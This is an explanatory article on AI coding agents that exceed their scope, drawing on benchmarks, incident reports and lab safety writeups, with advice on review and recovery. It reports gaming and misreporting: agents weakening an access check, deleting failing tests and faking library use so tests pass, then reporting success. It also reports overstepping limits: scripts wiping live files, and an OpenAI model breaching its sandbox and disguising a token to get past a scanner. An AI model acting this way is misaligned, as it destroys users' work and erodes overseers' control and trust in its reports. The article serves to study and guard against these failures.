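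In another task, a path rule would have missed the unwanted change because it was in an ordinary source file that the agent was free to edit. Claude Code had to make a failing test pass, and the test failed because the program refused access to an administration page. Claude Code rewrote the access check to let everyone in, left a comment saying that the real check would go there, and reported the problem as fixed.

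#### A statement of consent

Qu and colleagues also tested whether agents behave better when the request states what they may do. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one had a "Scope of consent" section, and ran them all with Claude Code.

| Model in Claude Code | Overeager with the statement | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
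| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The study's best-known result, the increase from 0.0% to 17.1%, comes from GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model. The researchers present it as a warning to benchmark designers, because an agent that has been told the limits no longer has to infer them. For developers, it suggests that writing down the limits is worthwhile.

The effect may be much smaller in general. In the 500-task benchmark, which also varied the style of the request and the contents of the folder, GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of tasks with no stated limits and 11.8% of tasks with explicit limits. That difference could easily be chance. Results on the smaller set were also unstable. MiniMax's rate without the statement was 21.1% in the first runs and 6.6% when the researchers repeated them with a different random seed.

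#### Differences between harnesses

Three of the models ran in all four harnesses.

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues call the first three harnesses permissive, with rates from 5.4% to 27.7%. They describe OpenHands, with rates from 0.2% to 4.5%, as a harness that asks before it continues. OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its lower rates were not simply the result of doing less.

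The harness must cause much of the gap, because the models and tasks were the same. But the comparison can't show which part of the harness matters. Approval prompts are an unlikely explanation because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers switched off interactive confirmation, including OpenHands' confirmation mode. The harnesses still differed in their standing instructions, their tools and perhaps how readily the agent ended a turn with a question. In one run, OpenHands with GLM-4.6 didn't ask before deleting a file marked "do not delete".

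OpenHands also had twice as long to finish each task, and the researchers left out its runs that timed out. With GLM-4.6, only 12 runs timed out. Even if all 12 had been overeager, OpenHands's rate would have been 6.8%, still about half that of the other harnesses.

The 27.7% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 is less reliable. The researchers report 14 critical violations for this pairing but also say that 8.8% of its runs contained one, which would fit about 160 runs, not the 500 they give. All the rates may also be somewhat too high. Two people checked a sample of 50 runs and confirmed 19 of the 25 that the automatic judge had flagged, though they found none that it had missed.

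*SNARE* generates its scenarios separately for each pairing of harness and model. It also checks for files that the agent added or deleted without being asked, so it should catch clutter that no prepared trap covers.

### Why existing limits fail in practice

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused damage. The reports show how things go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because people are more likely to report problems than uneventful use.

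In the 207 reports of harm or attacks, agents mostly overwrote files (44%) or deleted them (39%). In the rest, they leaked secrets. In 42% of the reports, the harm was outside the project, where a sandbox might have prevented it. A sandbox would have done little to prevent the other cases, because an agent usually needs write access to project files. Of the reports that mention whether the user recovered the files, 40% describe a permanent loss of some or all of them.

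The model contributed to the problem in 168 of the 290 reports, for example by pursuing the wrong goal or taking in too many files. In 28 cases, it had lost the user's instruction when the harness shortened a long conversation. Problems with the harness's limits contributed in 218 reports and user approval in 105, and many reports involved more than one cause. The harness figure partly reflects who was reporting, since security researchers look for flaws in these limits.

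Zhong and colleagues also compared the default settings of six harnesses in early 2026. In the table below, the middle columns apply to each harness's own file tools, and the last column applies to shell commands.

| Harness | Edits inside the project | Access outside the project | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses to write | On, but can offer to rerun a command without it |
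| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks | Refuses | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can offer to rerun a command without it |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

(Claude Code's row predates auto mode.) A developer who moves from one product to another can't assume that the same protection is in place.

Strict settings can also cause problems. In 41 reports, the sandbox didn't suit the work, for instance because it blocked a test suite or a build. Repeated offers to rerun commands without the sandbox lead some users to turn it off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

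### Holding changes back for review

Zhong and colleagues' proposal is to let the agent work freely but keep its changes away from the real files until the user accepts them. They built this as YoloFS, a file system for Linux that works in four steps:

1. The agent's commands run on top of YoloFS, which shows the normal files but stores every change separately.
2. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. If the list looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot.
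3. Nobody can undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before a command opens a protected file. The prompt names the file.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and accepts or discards them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

YoloFS was tested on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 failed to prevent the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks. With it, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the agent accepted the changes as normal, but the changes remained in storage and the real files were intact. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent saw the deletion but thought it was part of the deployment.

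Those three cases count as correctable by the user, but no user took part. A user in a hurry might have accepted the changes, as the agent did. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, so an unexpected deletion was easy to see, but it would be harder to see in a change to forty files.

A second test used 112 routine file operations. Claude Code completed 98% of them without YoloFS and 99% with it, and the number of user responses it needed fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Codex CLI completed all of them and also needed 0.4 responses per task. The test program approved every request automatically, so these figures measure interruptions but not how well people decide which requests to approve.

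Staging works best against overreach, because an unexpected deletion is easy to notice in a list of changed files. A user could also notice a misplaced file there if they know where it should have gone. They could easily miss the second rate limiter, because it would be listed as just another new file with a sensible name.

### Giving the agent narrower tools

A developer can also restrict what an agent can request. Do and colleagues tested this in their benchmark, SWE-MISBEHAVIOR, which has about 7,400 tasks and checks for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. These include boundary violations, such as creating, changing or deleting files not mentioned in the request, and plain failures, such as invalid code.

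Violations were common even in simple jobs. When the task was only to run or test one function, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 left an unrequested file behind in 79% of runs. Some of those files may be defensible, because the task allowed a separate test script where necessary. OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed existing files in 30% of such runs. Do and colleagues trace this to OpenHands' file tool, which combines reading and writing and keeps write access even when the agent only has to read.

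The written rules and extra tools that reduced reading errors also affected overall misbehaviour. These runs again used Gemini 2.5 Flash. One of the tools replaces the body of a single function and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

| What the agent had | Average misbehaviour, smolagents | Average misbehaviour, OpenHands | Unrequested files, smolagents | Unrequested files, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
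| Its usual tools | 12.8% | 18.2% | 6.7% | 6.4% |
| Written rules added | 13.0% | 17.0% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Five special tools added | 10.5% | 15.8% | 2.3% | 8.1% |
| Rules and tools selected for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

Written rules alone made little difference. When the agent had all five tools at once, it sometimes picked the wrong one, and in smolagents the share of failed tasks rose from 32.1% to 52.6%. The version in the last row, called CODE-KIT, has another model choose the rules and tools that suit each task. It reduced average misbehaviour by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, and the agents failed fewer tasks than with their usual tools.

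CODE-KIT is not a hard limit, however. OpenHands still had its ordinary editor and shell, and it continued to make some unrequested changes with them. The researchers also tested Progent, which blocks actions that its permissions don't allow. Progent cut the share of OpenHands runs with unnecessary changes to the environment from 26.2% to 12.2%. But the share of runs in which the agent read the wrong files fell only from 59.9% to 57.8%, since blocking access to a file doesn't make the agent open the one it needs.

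Restricting an agent's tools is easiest when the task is narrow. A developer who wants to know why a test fails can start a session in which the agent can read and search files but can't edit them or run commands. This stops the agent from treating her question as permission to change the code, which is one of the common forms of overreach that Tang and colleagues found.

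## Checking the result and undoing it

An agent can respect every permission and still put a business rule in a request handler, and the developer will find out only if she reviews the diff. Reading it from top to bottom wastes time, because she may study a function for ten minutes before she notices that the project already had one. It is quicker to start with checks that take seconds and may shorten the reading:

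1. **List the new and deleted files.** `git status --short -uall` shows both. A plain `git diff` leaves out new files that Git isn't tracking yet.
2. **Check each path.** The file should be in the right copy of the project, the right folder and the right layer.
3. **Look for new dependencies.** In a JavaScript project, these appear in `package.json` and its lock file.
4. **Compare the diff with the request, in both directions.** Each change should have a reason in the request, and each sentence of the request should have a matching change.
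5. **Search for existing code that does the same job.** Searching for what the code does ("limit", "price") works better than searching for the agent's function names, which are new.
6. **Read the logic** of whatever is left.
7. **Run the tests.** Then disable the new code for a moment and confirm that the new tests fail.

This order is practical advice, and no study has compared it with another.

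### The login limit, reviewed

Suppose the shop's developer sends the detailed version of her request, which names every file. The agent reports that the limit works on the website and in the mobile app and that all tests pass. Its diff adds 209 lines and removes 37 across nine files.

| File | Agent's diff | Decision | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| `src/services/lockout.ts` | New, +62 | Keep, but replace the counter | +45 |
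| `tests/lockout.test.ts` | New, +48 | Move to `src/services` and extend | +60 |
| `LOGIN_LIMIT_SUMMARY.md` | New, +74 | Delete | None |
| `src/api/login.test.ts` | Deleted, −36 | Restore and update one line | +1, −1 |
| `src/api/login.ts` | +3 | Keep | +3 |
| `src/api/mobileLogin.ts` | +12 | Keep 3 lines, move 9 to `lockout.ts` | +3 |
| `src/services/password.ts` | +1, −1 | Undo | None |
| `package.json` | +1 | Undo | None |
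| `package-lock.json` | +8 | Undo | None |

The list of files already shows two problems. She can delete the summary document immediately. The deleted test file is more serious. One of its tests sent six wrong passwords and expected the same answer each time. That contradicts the new limit, so the agent deleted the whole file. She restores it and corrects the one expected answer.

Next, she checks the file paths. The agent put its new test in `tests`, a common place for tests but not the one she had named. The dependency files list a new package for date calculations. She had clicked "yes" without reading when the harness prompted her to approve the installation.

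She compares the diff with the request and finds that the agent raised the minimum password length, although she had told it to leave the password rules alone. She also looks for the code that resets the count after a successful login. It is in the mobile handler, so the count never resets on the website. She moves those nine lines into a function in `lockout.ts` that both handlers already call.

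A developer searches the codebase for "limit" and finds an existing rate limiter. She replaces the agent's 30-line counter with four lines that call the limiter, then uninstalls the date package, which only the counter used.

She now has 45 lines of logic to read instead of 62, and they contain a bug. The code counts attempts by the email address exactly as the customer typed it, so an attacker who writes `Ana@` instead of `ana@` gets five more guesses at the same account. She makes it count by customer number and adds 12 lines of tests for this case and for the reset on the website. The tests pass, and they fail when she disables the new rule. She merges a change to five files that adds 112 lines and removes one.

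### Why the report and the tests are not enough

The agent's statement about the tests was true only because it had deleted a test that would have failed. In real sessions, the agent's report may be wrong, as it was in nearly a quarter of the episodes Tang and colleagues collected.

An agent's output may already contain evidence against its report, and searching the log for "failed" takes a few seconds. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 cases in which an agent's work failed grading. In at least 43 of them (14%), a test that failed in grading had already appeared in the agent's test output, and its last mention there showed a failure. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary of the results.

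Passing tests can mislead in another way. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) studied what happens when an agent can run the tests used to judge its work. The agent had to rebuild a data table written with React, a toolkit for web interfaces, as a library that other programs could reuse, written with a rival toolkit, Angular. The working React table was the specification, so there was little ambiguity about the required behaviour. The new table had to appear on a page before it could be tested, so the 222 tests ran against a demo page that was meant to use the library.

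Copilot CLI made 18 runs, nine each with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, under three conditions:

- The agent had no access to the tests.
- The agent could run the tests and see the name and result of each, but not their code. Its instructions called them a development aid and not the goal.
- The agent could run the tests in the same way, but its instructions left out that warning and some other guidance.

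The researchers also checked whether four features (selection, sorting, column resizing and grid navigation) were really in the library.

| Condition | Tests passed, Opus 4.7 | Tests passed, GPT-5.5 | Runs in which the demo bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165 to 189 | 148 to 173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222 | 161 to 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, without the warning | 222 | 221 to 222 | 5 of 6 |

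Without the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221 of them. But in seven of those 11, the agent wrote at least one of the four features directly into the demo page, and the library's version was missing or unused. In the twelfth run, GPT-5.5 never ran the tests. It delivered a real library that passed 161.

To confirm that a library was unused, Ma and colleagues replaced the relevant code with an empty function and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, 12 of the 29 failed. Step 7 of the review procedure uses the same check.

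The agents' closing messages did not mention the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported a finished table with 222 tests passed, but the code was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library folder. The agents also skipped work that the supplied tests didn't cover. Claude wrote its own unit tests in all three runs without the supplied tests, but in none of the six runs with them.

The study used one task, one harness and two models, with three runs for each combination, so it can't show how common the problem is. The set-up made the shortcut easy, since the agents wrote the demo page that the tests examined. The researchers had to write demo pages for the runs without tests, so the scores for those runs depend partly on the researchers' work. Several instructions differed between the second and third conditions, so the warning may not explain why the second had fewer bypassed libraries.

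Tests are still worth giving to an agent. In the experiments by Peng and colleagues, runnable examples helped agents far more than answers to questions did. But the tests should use the program as its users do. If neither handler called the shop's new lockout function, a test that logs in through both handlers would fail, but a test that calls the function directly would still pass.

### Having the agent or the tests trim the diff

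The developer could automate part of the clean-up. Goel and colleagues also tried three ways of removing unneeded code without using the benchmark's hidden tests.

The first was to stop the agent as soon as its own tests passed. This raised the share of needed code only from 70% to 71%, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

In the second, a self-audit, the researchers showed a model the issue and its own finished diff, and asked it to justify every block and drop any it couldn't. For a few models, they gave the diff to a closely related model instead. In the third, pruning, a program undid each block in turn and left it out if the chosen tests still passed.

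| Method | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks it removed | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |

(Needed code here includes untested behaviour that the original developer's patch also has.)

The self-audit rarely breaks anything but misses about two thirds of the unneeded code. Pruning finds about two thirds of the unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes was needed. Most of the wrongly removed blocks implemented behaviour that no available test exercised. Pruning also worked on only 2,495 of the 6,724 patches, mainly because the other runs contained no test command that could run on its own. The audit covered 6,345 patches, so the two methods were not tested on the same sample.

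The audit is the better first step for a developer because it takes one extra request and rarely does harm. Pruning is too destructive to apply automatically, but she can review the list of blocks it would remove, which will include both clutter and useful code that needs a test.

### Removing old code

Unwanted code is harder to remove once it has been in the project for a while and other code may depend on it. In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents remove such code. They took code that developers had deleted from 34 Python projects and put it back into newer versions, where it made tests fail. In each of the 200 tasks, an agent had to find the obsolete code and remove it without damaging the current code. The correct solution deleted an average of 257 lines in 16 files.

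The best of seven models, GPT-6 Astra, got every test to pass in only 23% of the tasks, though it deleted 76% of the obsolete lines on average. Telling the agent which files contained old code helped some models but not others. On a set of 40 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate rose from 15% to 27.5%, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 20% to 17.5%.

When Yuan and colleagues gave three models a general request to repair the program, without mentioning cleanup, the share of obsolete lines the models deleted fell by 28 to 37 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's share, for example, fell from 69% to 37%. The share of broken tests the models repaired changed far less, so they evidently made the tests pass by working around much of the old code. A developer who asks for a replacement should therefore also ask the agent to delete the code it replaces.

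Agents also sometimes deleted too much. In 115 runs, a test file that had passed before the clean-up failed afterwards, and in 72 of these the agent had also repaired at least one other test file. In one run, the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a passing test that checked only that the method was gone.

These tasks are harder than removing one duplicate function, and the old code in them was added artificially. In a real project, obsolete code often causes no test to fail. The agents also had only an hour per task. Several slower models used the full hour, though GPT-6 Astra almost always finished in time. The shop's developer will find it easier to remove the second counter before merging, while the diff still lists every line of it.

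### Getting back to a working version

If a change is bad enough, undoing it is quicker than repairing it. This works best if the developer commits her own work before each task, so that the diff contains only the agent's changes and she can discard them without losing her own. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, a blog post by the developer yurukusa, collects three user reports from April and May 2026 in which Claude Code's own Git commands destroyed uncommitted work. Three reports are not enough to estimate how often this happens, but committing before each task takes only seconds.

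For a longer job, she can review and commit one step at a time, such as the business rule and then the two handlers. If the second step turns out badly, she can undo it and keep the first.

| What went wrong | How to undo it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| An unwanted edit or deletion, not yet committed | `git restore` with the file name | It also discards her own uncommitted edits to that file |
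| Unwanted new files | `git clean -n` to list them, then `git clean -f` | It deletes every untracked file, including hers |
| A committed change that proves wrong | `git revert` with the commit's ID | It can't undo effects outside the repository, such as a changed database |
| A bad turn in a Claude Code session | `/rewind` | It misses anything that shell commands changed |
| A damaged disk or repository | A fresh copy from the remote server | It has only what she pushed |

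Claude Code's rewind feature saves a checkpoint before each message from the user. According to Anthropic, rewinding undoes only edits made with Claude Code's own file tools. It doesn't restore files that the agent deleted with a shell command or files that are links to other files, and it usually doesn't undo edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts). Anthropic says that in the version for developers who build their own agents, rewinding also leaves new folders in place, so a stray `src` folder would remain. Anthropic also says the feature doesn't replace Git.

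Git normally stores a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project, so one accident can destroy both. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that this happened to a developer in September 2026. He had asked Claude Code for 11 repairs to software that analysed historical stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. Ten repairs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy of the project.

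The old copy held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder that looks normal but points to another folder, and these pointed to the live project. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the existing script couldn't refresh the copy, so the agent wrote its own script to clear it. That script followed the junctions and deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, including 48,218 from the live project.

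The agent's script had a safeguard, but accounts differ on why it failed. TechRadar says the safeguard protected the junctions themselves but not the folders below them. Volny.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says it recognised symbolic links, another kind of pointer, but not junctions.

The script also deleted the parts of the `.git` folder that held the project's stored contents and history. Git could still list 7,221 file paths but could not restore the files. The agent correctly told the developer straight away that it had broken something, but this was too late to prevent the loss. The developer admitted that he had not been using GitHub properly, and Infobae's *Un agente de IA de Claude borra miles de archivos en segundos* (2026) concludes that a local repository is not an independent backup.

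The only source for this story is the developer's own Reddit post, which has since been deleted. The articles repeat his figures without reporting any independent check. The mechanism is plausible, though, because a deletion script that follows links can delete files far outside the folder it starts in.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude wrote a test for a deletion script, and the test's clean-up step deleted the home folder of another developer, Sebastien Guillemot. He had no daily backup, but he recovered most of his data from Git, his session logs and Nix, a tool that manages installed software.

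Pushing each commit to a remote server would have saved most of the first developer's project, provided the files were in Git. Pushing doesn't protect uncommitted work or files that Git ignores, such as the shop's `.env` with its passwords, so those need a separate backup that the agent can't write to. An agent that is allowed to force-push can also overwrite a branch's history on the remote, so the developer should set the server to block forced pushes to the main branch.

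## What these failures show about control

Backups and blocked pushes guard against an agent doing what the developer told it not to do. People disagree about how long developers will need such precautions. Some expect the trouble to fade as models improve, because better models misunderstand less and make fewer mistakes of every kind. Others expect it to persist, because training rewards finishing work more than staying within limits. Still others think control depends less on the model than on the harness and the people who review the model's work.

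All three explanations can be partly true, but they predict different things. If the first is right, each new model should stay within its limits better than the last. If the second is right, models should improve faster at passing tests than at obeying instructions. If the third is right, the same model should behave well in some set-ups and badly in others.

### Trends from February 2025 to April 2026

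The best support for the first view comes from the sessions that Tang and colleagues collected. They fitted a straight line to the number of episodes per user turn, using only months with more than 400 episodes. The line falls by 0.000264 per day, or about 12 fewer episodes per 100 turns over the fifteen months. That is a steep drop, since the averages for the whole period were about 13 per 100 turns in the IDE and 5 on the command line.

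Part of the drop comes from a change in the sample, since most of the CLI sessions date from the later months. But even a complete switch from IDE to CLI would lower the rate by only about 8 episodes per 100 turns, so if these figures are comparable, something else must have contributed. Better models are the obvious candidate. Developers may also have complained less because they were reading less of the code.

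The mix of complaints also changed. The table shows whether each symptom's share of all episodes rose or fell. "Unclear" means the trend was not statistically significant.

| Symptom | All sessions | IDE only | CLI only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint violation | Up | Up | Up |
| Inaccurate self-reporting | Up | Unclear | Unclear |
| Overreach | Down | Down | Unclear |
| Faulty implementation | Down | Down | Unclear |
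| Wrong project diagnosis | Down | Down | Unclear |
| Misread intent | Down | Unclear | Unclear |

The larger share in the first row doesn't show that agents break rules more often than they used to, because a share can rise while the rate falls, as happened on the command line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 turns in early 2025 contained 120 episodes, of which 36 (30%) were constraint violations, and that 1,000 turns a year later contained 60 episodes, of which 27 (45%) were violations. The share rose by half, but violations fell from 3.6 to 2.7 per 100 turns. When the overall rate halves, the share has to more than double before violations become more frequent. Tang and colleagues don't report the rate of each symptom over time, so broken rules may have become more or less frequent.

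Overreach and faulty code clearly became rarer per turn, because their shares of the total fell while the total was also falling.

The rise in inaccurate reports is the least certain of the trends. It isn't significant in the IDE or on the command line when each is analyzed separately. Inaccurate reports make up a larger share of complaints on the command line (27%) than in the IDE (20%), so the growth in command-line sessions would have raised the overall share even if no agent's reports had become less accurate.

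### What training rewards

Tang and colleagues suggest that reward signals may explain the pattern. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A program can easily check whether tests pass, but it is harder to check whether the agent respected the developer's wishes or reported its work honestly.

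Published training methods fit this description. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites DeepSWE, an open-source agent (not the benchmark of the same name) trained with verified task completion as the only reward. A second survey, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), calls optimising for verifiable outcomes a primary use of reinforcement learning in such agents. With a reward like that, the misplaced login limit scores the same as the one in `src/services`, so training does not favour either.

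The sessions offer some support for this explanation. Constraint violations and faulty code appeared in the same session 0.71 times as often as expected by chance, and constraint violations and wrong diagnoses 0.75 times as often. Obeying rules and writing correct code therefore look like separate abilities, and one could improve without the other.

Reward signals don't explain the trend in overreach well. A reward based on tests gives no direct incentive to stay within scope, yet overreach fell, both per turn and as a share of complaints. Developers may also have given agents more rules to break as instruction files spread, which would raise the share of violations without any change in training. Tang and colleagues also couldn't compare models trained in different ways, because SpecStory doesn't record which model was running and nearly 95% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat came from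 Claude models. They offer reward signals as one possible explanation, and the data can't support a stronger claim.

#### Composer 2

At least one company now rewards more than correctness. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained its own coding model from the open model Kimi K2.5, in the same harness its customers use. The main reward is for solving the task, but Cursor adds smaller rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool use, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished.

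The model's developers also watched for bad habits that appeared during training and added rewards to counter them. At one point the model began leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments, and at another it stopped using any tool except the terminal. Nobody had asked for either, so training can create unwanted habits as well as remove them.

How much a behaviour reward changes the model depends on the arithmetic. Cursor's method samples several attempts at the same task and compares each with the group:

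advantage = reward for this attempt − average reward in the group

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Some methods then divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose four attempts pass the tests and earn 1 point each, but one loses 0.02 for an untidy comment. Its advantage is −0.015, which becomes −1.73 after the division. In another group, where two attempts pass and two fail, each failed attempt gets −1 after the same division, so the untidy comment would count for more than a failed task.

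Cursor leaves out the division for this reason. Without it, a behaviour reward counts only in proportion to its size, so someone at the company has to decide how many points a broken rule is worth compared with a failed test.

Cursor also charges the model for effort. The penalty depends on *x*, a weighted total of the text the model generates and reads from tools, its tool calls and its turns:

*C*(*x*) = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *q*))

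With *k* = 1 and *q* = 2, chosen here only for easy numbers, the penalty simplifies to 1 − 1/(1 + *x*). Going from one unit of effort to two adds 0.17 to the penalty, while going from nine to ten adds less than 0.01. On a small task, this should discourage an agent from writing five summary documents. It could equally discourage the agent from opening one more file to see whether a rate limiter already exists, though Cursor doesn't report testing for that.

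The company wrote separate tests for several of the failures described in earlier sections. They cover ambiguous requests, obedience to rules and prompts, and "eager editing", in which the agent changes code after the developer has only asked a question. The report's results section gives accuracy and cost but no scores for these tests, and it doesn't compare versions trained with and without the behaviour rewards. Composer 2 therefore shows that a company can train an agent on conduct, but not how well this works.

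### What OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026

Some kinds of damage are becoming rarer. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, thezvi writes that incidents of deleted data have fallen by about two thirds since GPT-5.2-Codex and that recovery is now possible about half the time, but still advises against trusting the model around deletions.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says that the company's September model is much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go outside the boundaries it has been given. In one of the company's tests, models had to cut the loading time of every page in a web app. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts, while Opus 5 achieved smaller gains and made unrequested changes to how the app behaved.

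These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the claim about boundaries rests on simulated scenarios. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but it assessed AI research ability and not alignment. The model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's safety report, says that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Misuse is a separate problem from scope, but this result suggests that a model can improve on one kind of limit and not on another.

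#### OpenAI's long-running model

The strongest evidence against a steady improvement comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), which describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and tested internally. When this model ran into a restriction, it often kept trying, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user.

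In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model in a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, the company's chat program, but the competition's instructions were to submit them as a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the competition's instructions. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in it and then opened the pull request.

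In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an authentication token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and put them back together when the program ran.

OpenAI paused access to the model and worked on both the model and the safeguards around it. It had found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs, and it says training for this kept the model aligned for longer, though it gives no figures. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because each step in a sequence like the one with the token can look acceptable on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be minor. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to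 stop if it had not timed out first.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

Two months later, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and Codex in October, partly because the model did not stay within scope well enough. All accounts of the decision go back to one report in the *Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on telling the user what work it had done.

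Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before finishing a task. Jain said it was hard to keep an agent within its scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

This is the clearest case for the second view. An agent that tries to get around every error message will finish more tasks, but it will also get around those that someone put there on purpose. In the OverEager-Bench task with the administration page, Claude Code made the test pass by letting everyone open the page. The same persistence would have been welcome if the test had failed because of a typo.

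The case doesn't show that the conflict is permanent, however. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, so it evidently thinks it can train the fault out. It also measured scope before release and held the model back because of the result, which suggests that it cares about more than finished tasks. Still, the newer model was worse than its predecessor at what the first view expects to improve.

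### The harness and the reviewer

The third view is based on the fact that the same model can behave very differently in different surroundings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in about 28% of runs in one harness and 1% in another. Tang and colleagues found that agents also respond to feedback from their tools. Among episodes with a visible resolution, agents corrected 20% of malformed commands themselves, compared with 3% of all problems. This is probably because the terminal reports a malformed command at once but shows no error when a business rule is in the wrong folder.

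The companies seem to accept this view too. Anthropic called Opus 5.5 its best model yet at staying within boundaries, and still added more controls around it. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) lists a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run and an open-source sandbox that security teams can inspect.

But the harness can't prevent every failure. OpenAI's long-running model found a hole in its sandbox, and Digital Trends reports that another of the company's agents later got through a gap in its network restrictions. A sandbox that contains a model that soon gives up may fail against one that spends an hour looking for a way out. Limits therefore work best on a model that rarely tests them, so the third view depends on some of the progress promised by the first.

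Reviewers are also limited by time. Tang and colleagues argue that most episodes in their study did little damage because developers noticed the problems and objected before they spread. They doubt that this protection will last as agents take on longer jobs in the background. One early tester quoted by Help Net Security left Opus 5.5 working on six repositories overnight, for more than 18 hours, and was delighted with the result, but nobody was there to object to problems early in the job. A person who reviews such a job in the morning has to rely more on the agent's own report, and accurate reporting was one of the things GPT-6.1 Astra got worse at.

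The third view is still the most useful for a developer choosing how to work today. She can't change how a company trains its model or wait for the next one, but she can decide what the agent has access to and how much work it does before she reviews the results.

### Misplaced files and unauthorised actions

In both the login limit in the wrong folder and the pull request on GitHub, the agent did its assigned task well enough to pass. Neither result was what the person wanted, and no test of the code would have revealed the problem. Both failures could even begin the same way, with an agent picking the wrong one of two plausible places to put something.

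The two cases differ in what the person had permitted. The shop's developer asked for new code and left the agent to decide where it went. An agent that chooses `src/api` has made a mistake about the project's conventions, perhaps because nobody told it what they were. OpenAI's model had been told where to post, and its sandbox blocked posting anywhere else. Following the competition's instructions over the user's might be explained as a misreading, but the model also spent an hour defeating the sandbox, which can't be explained that way.

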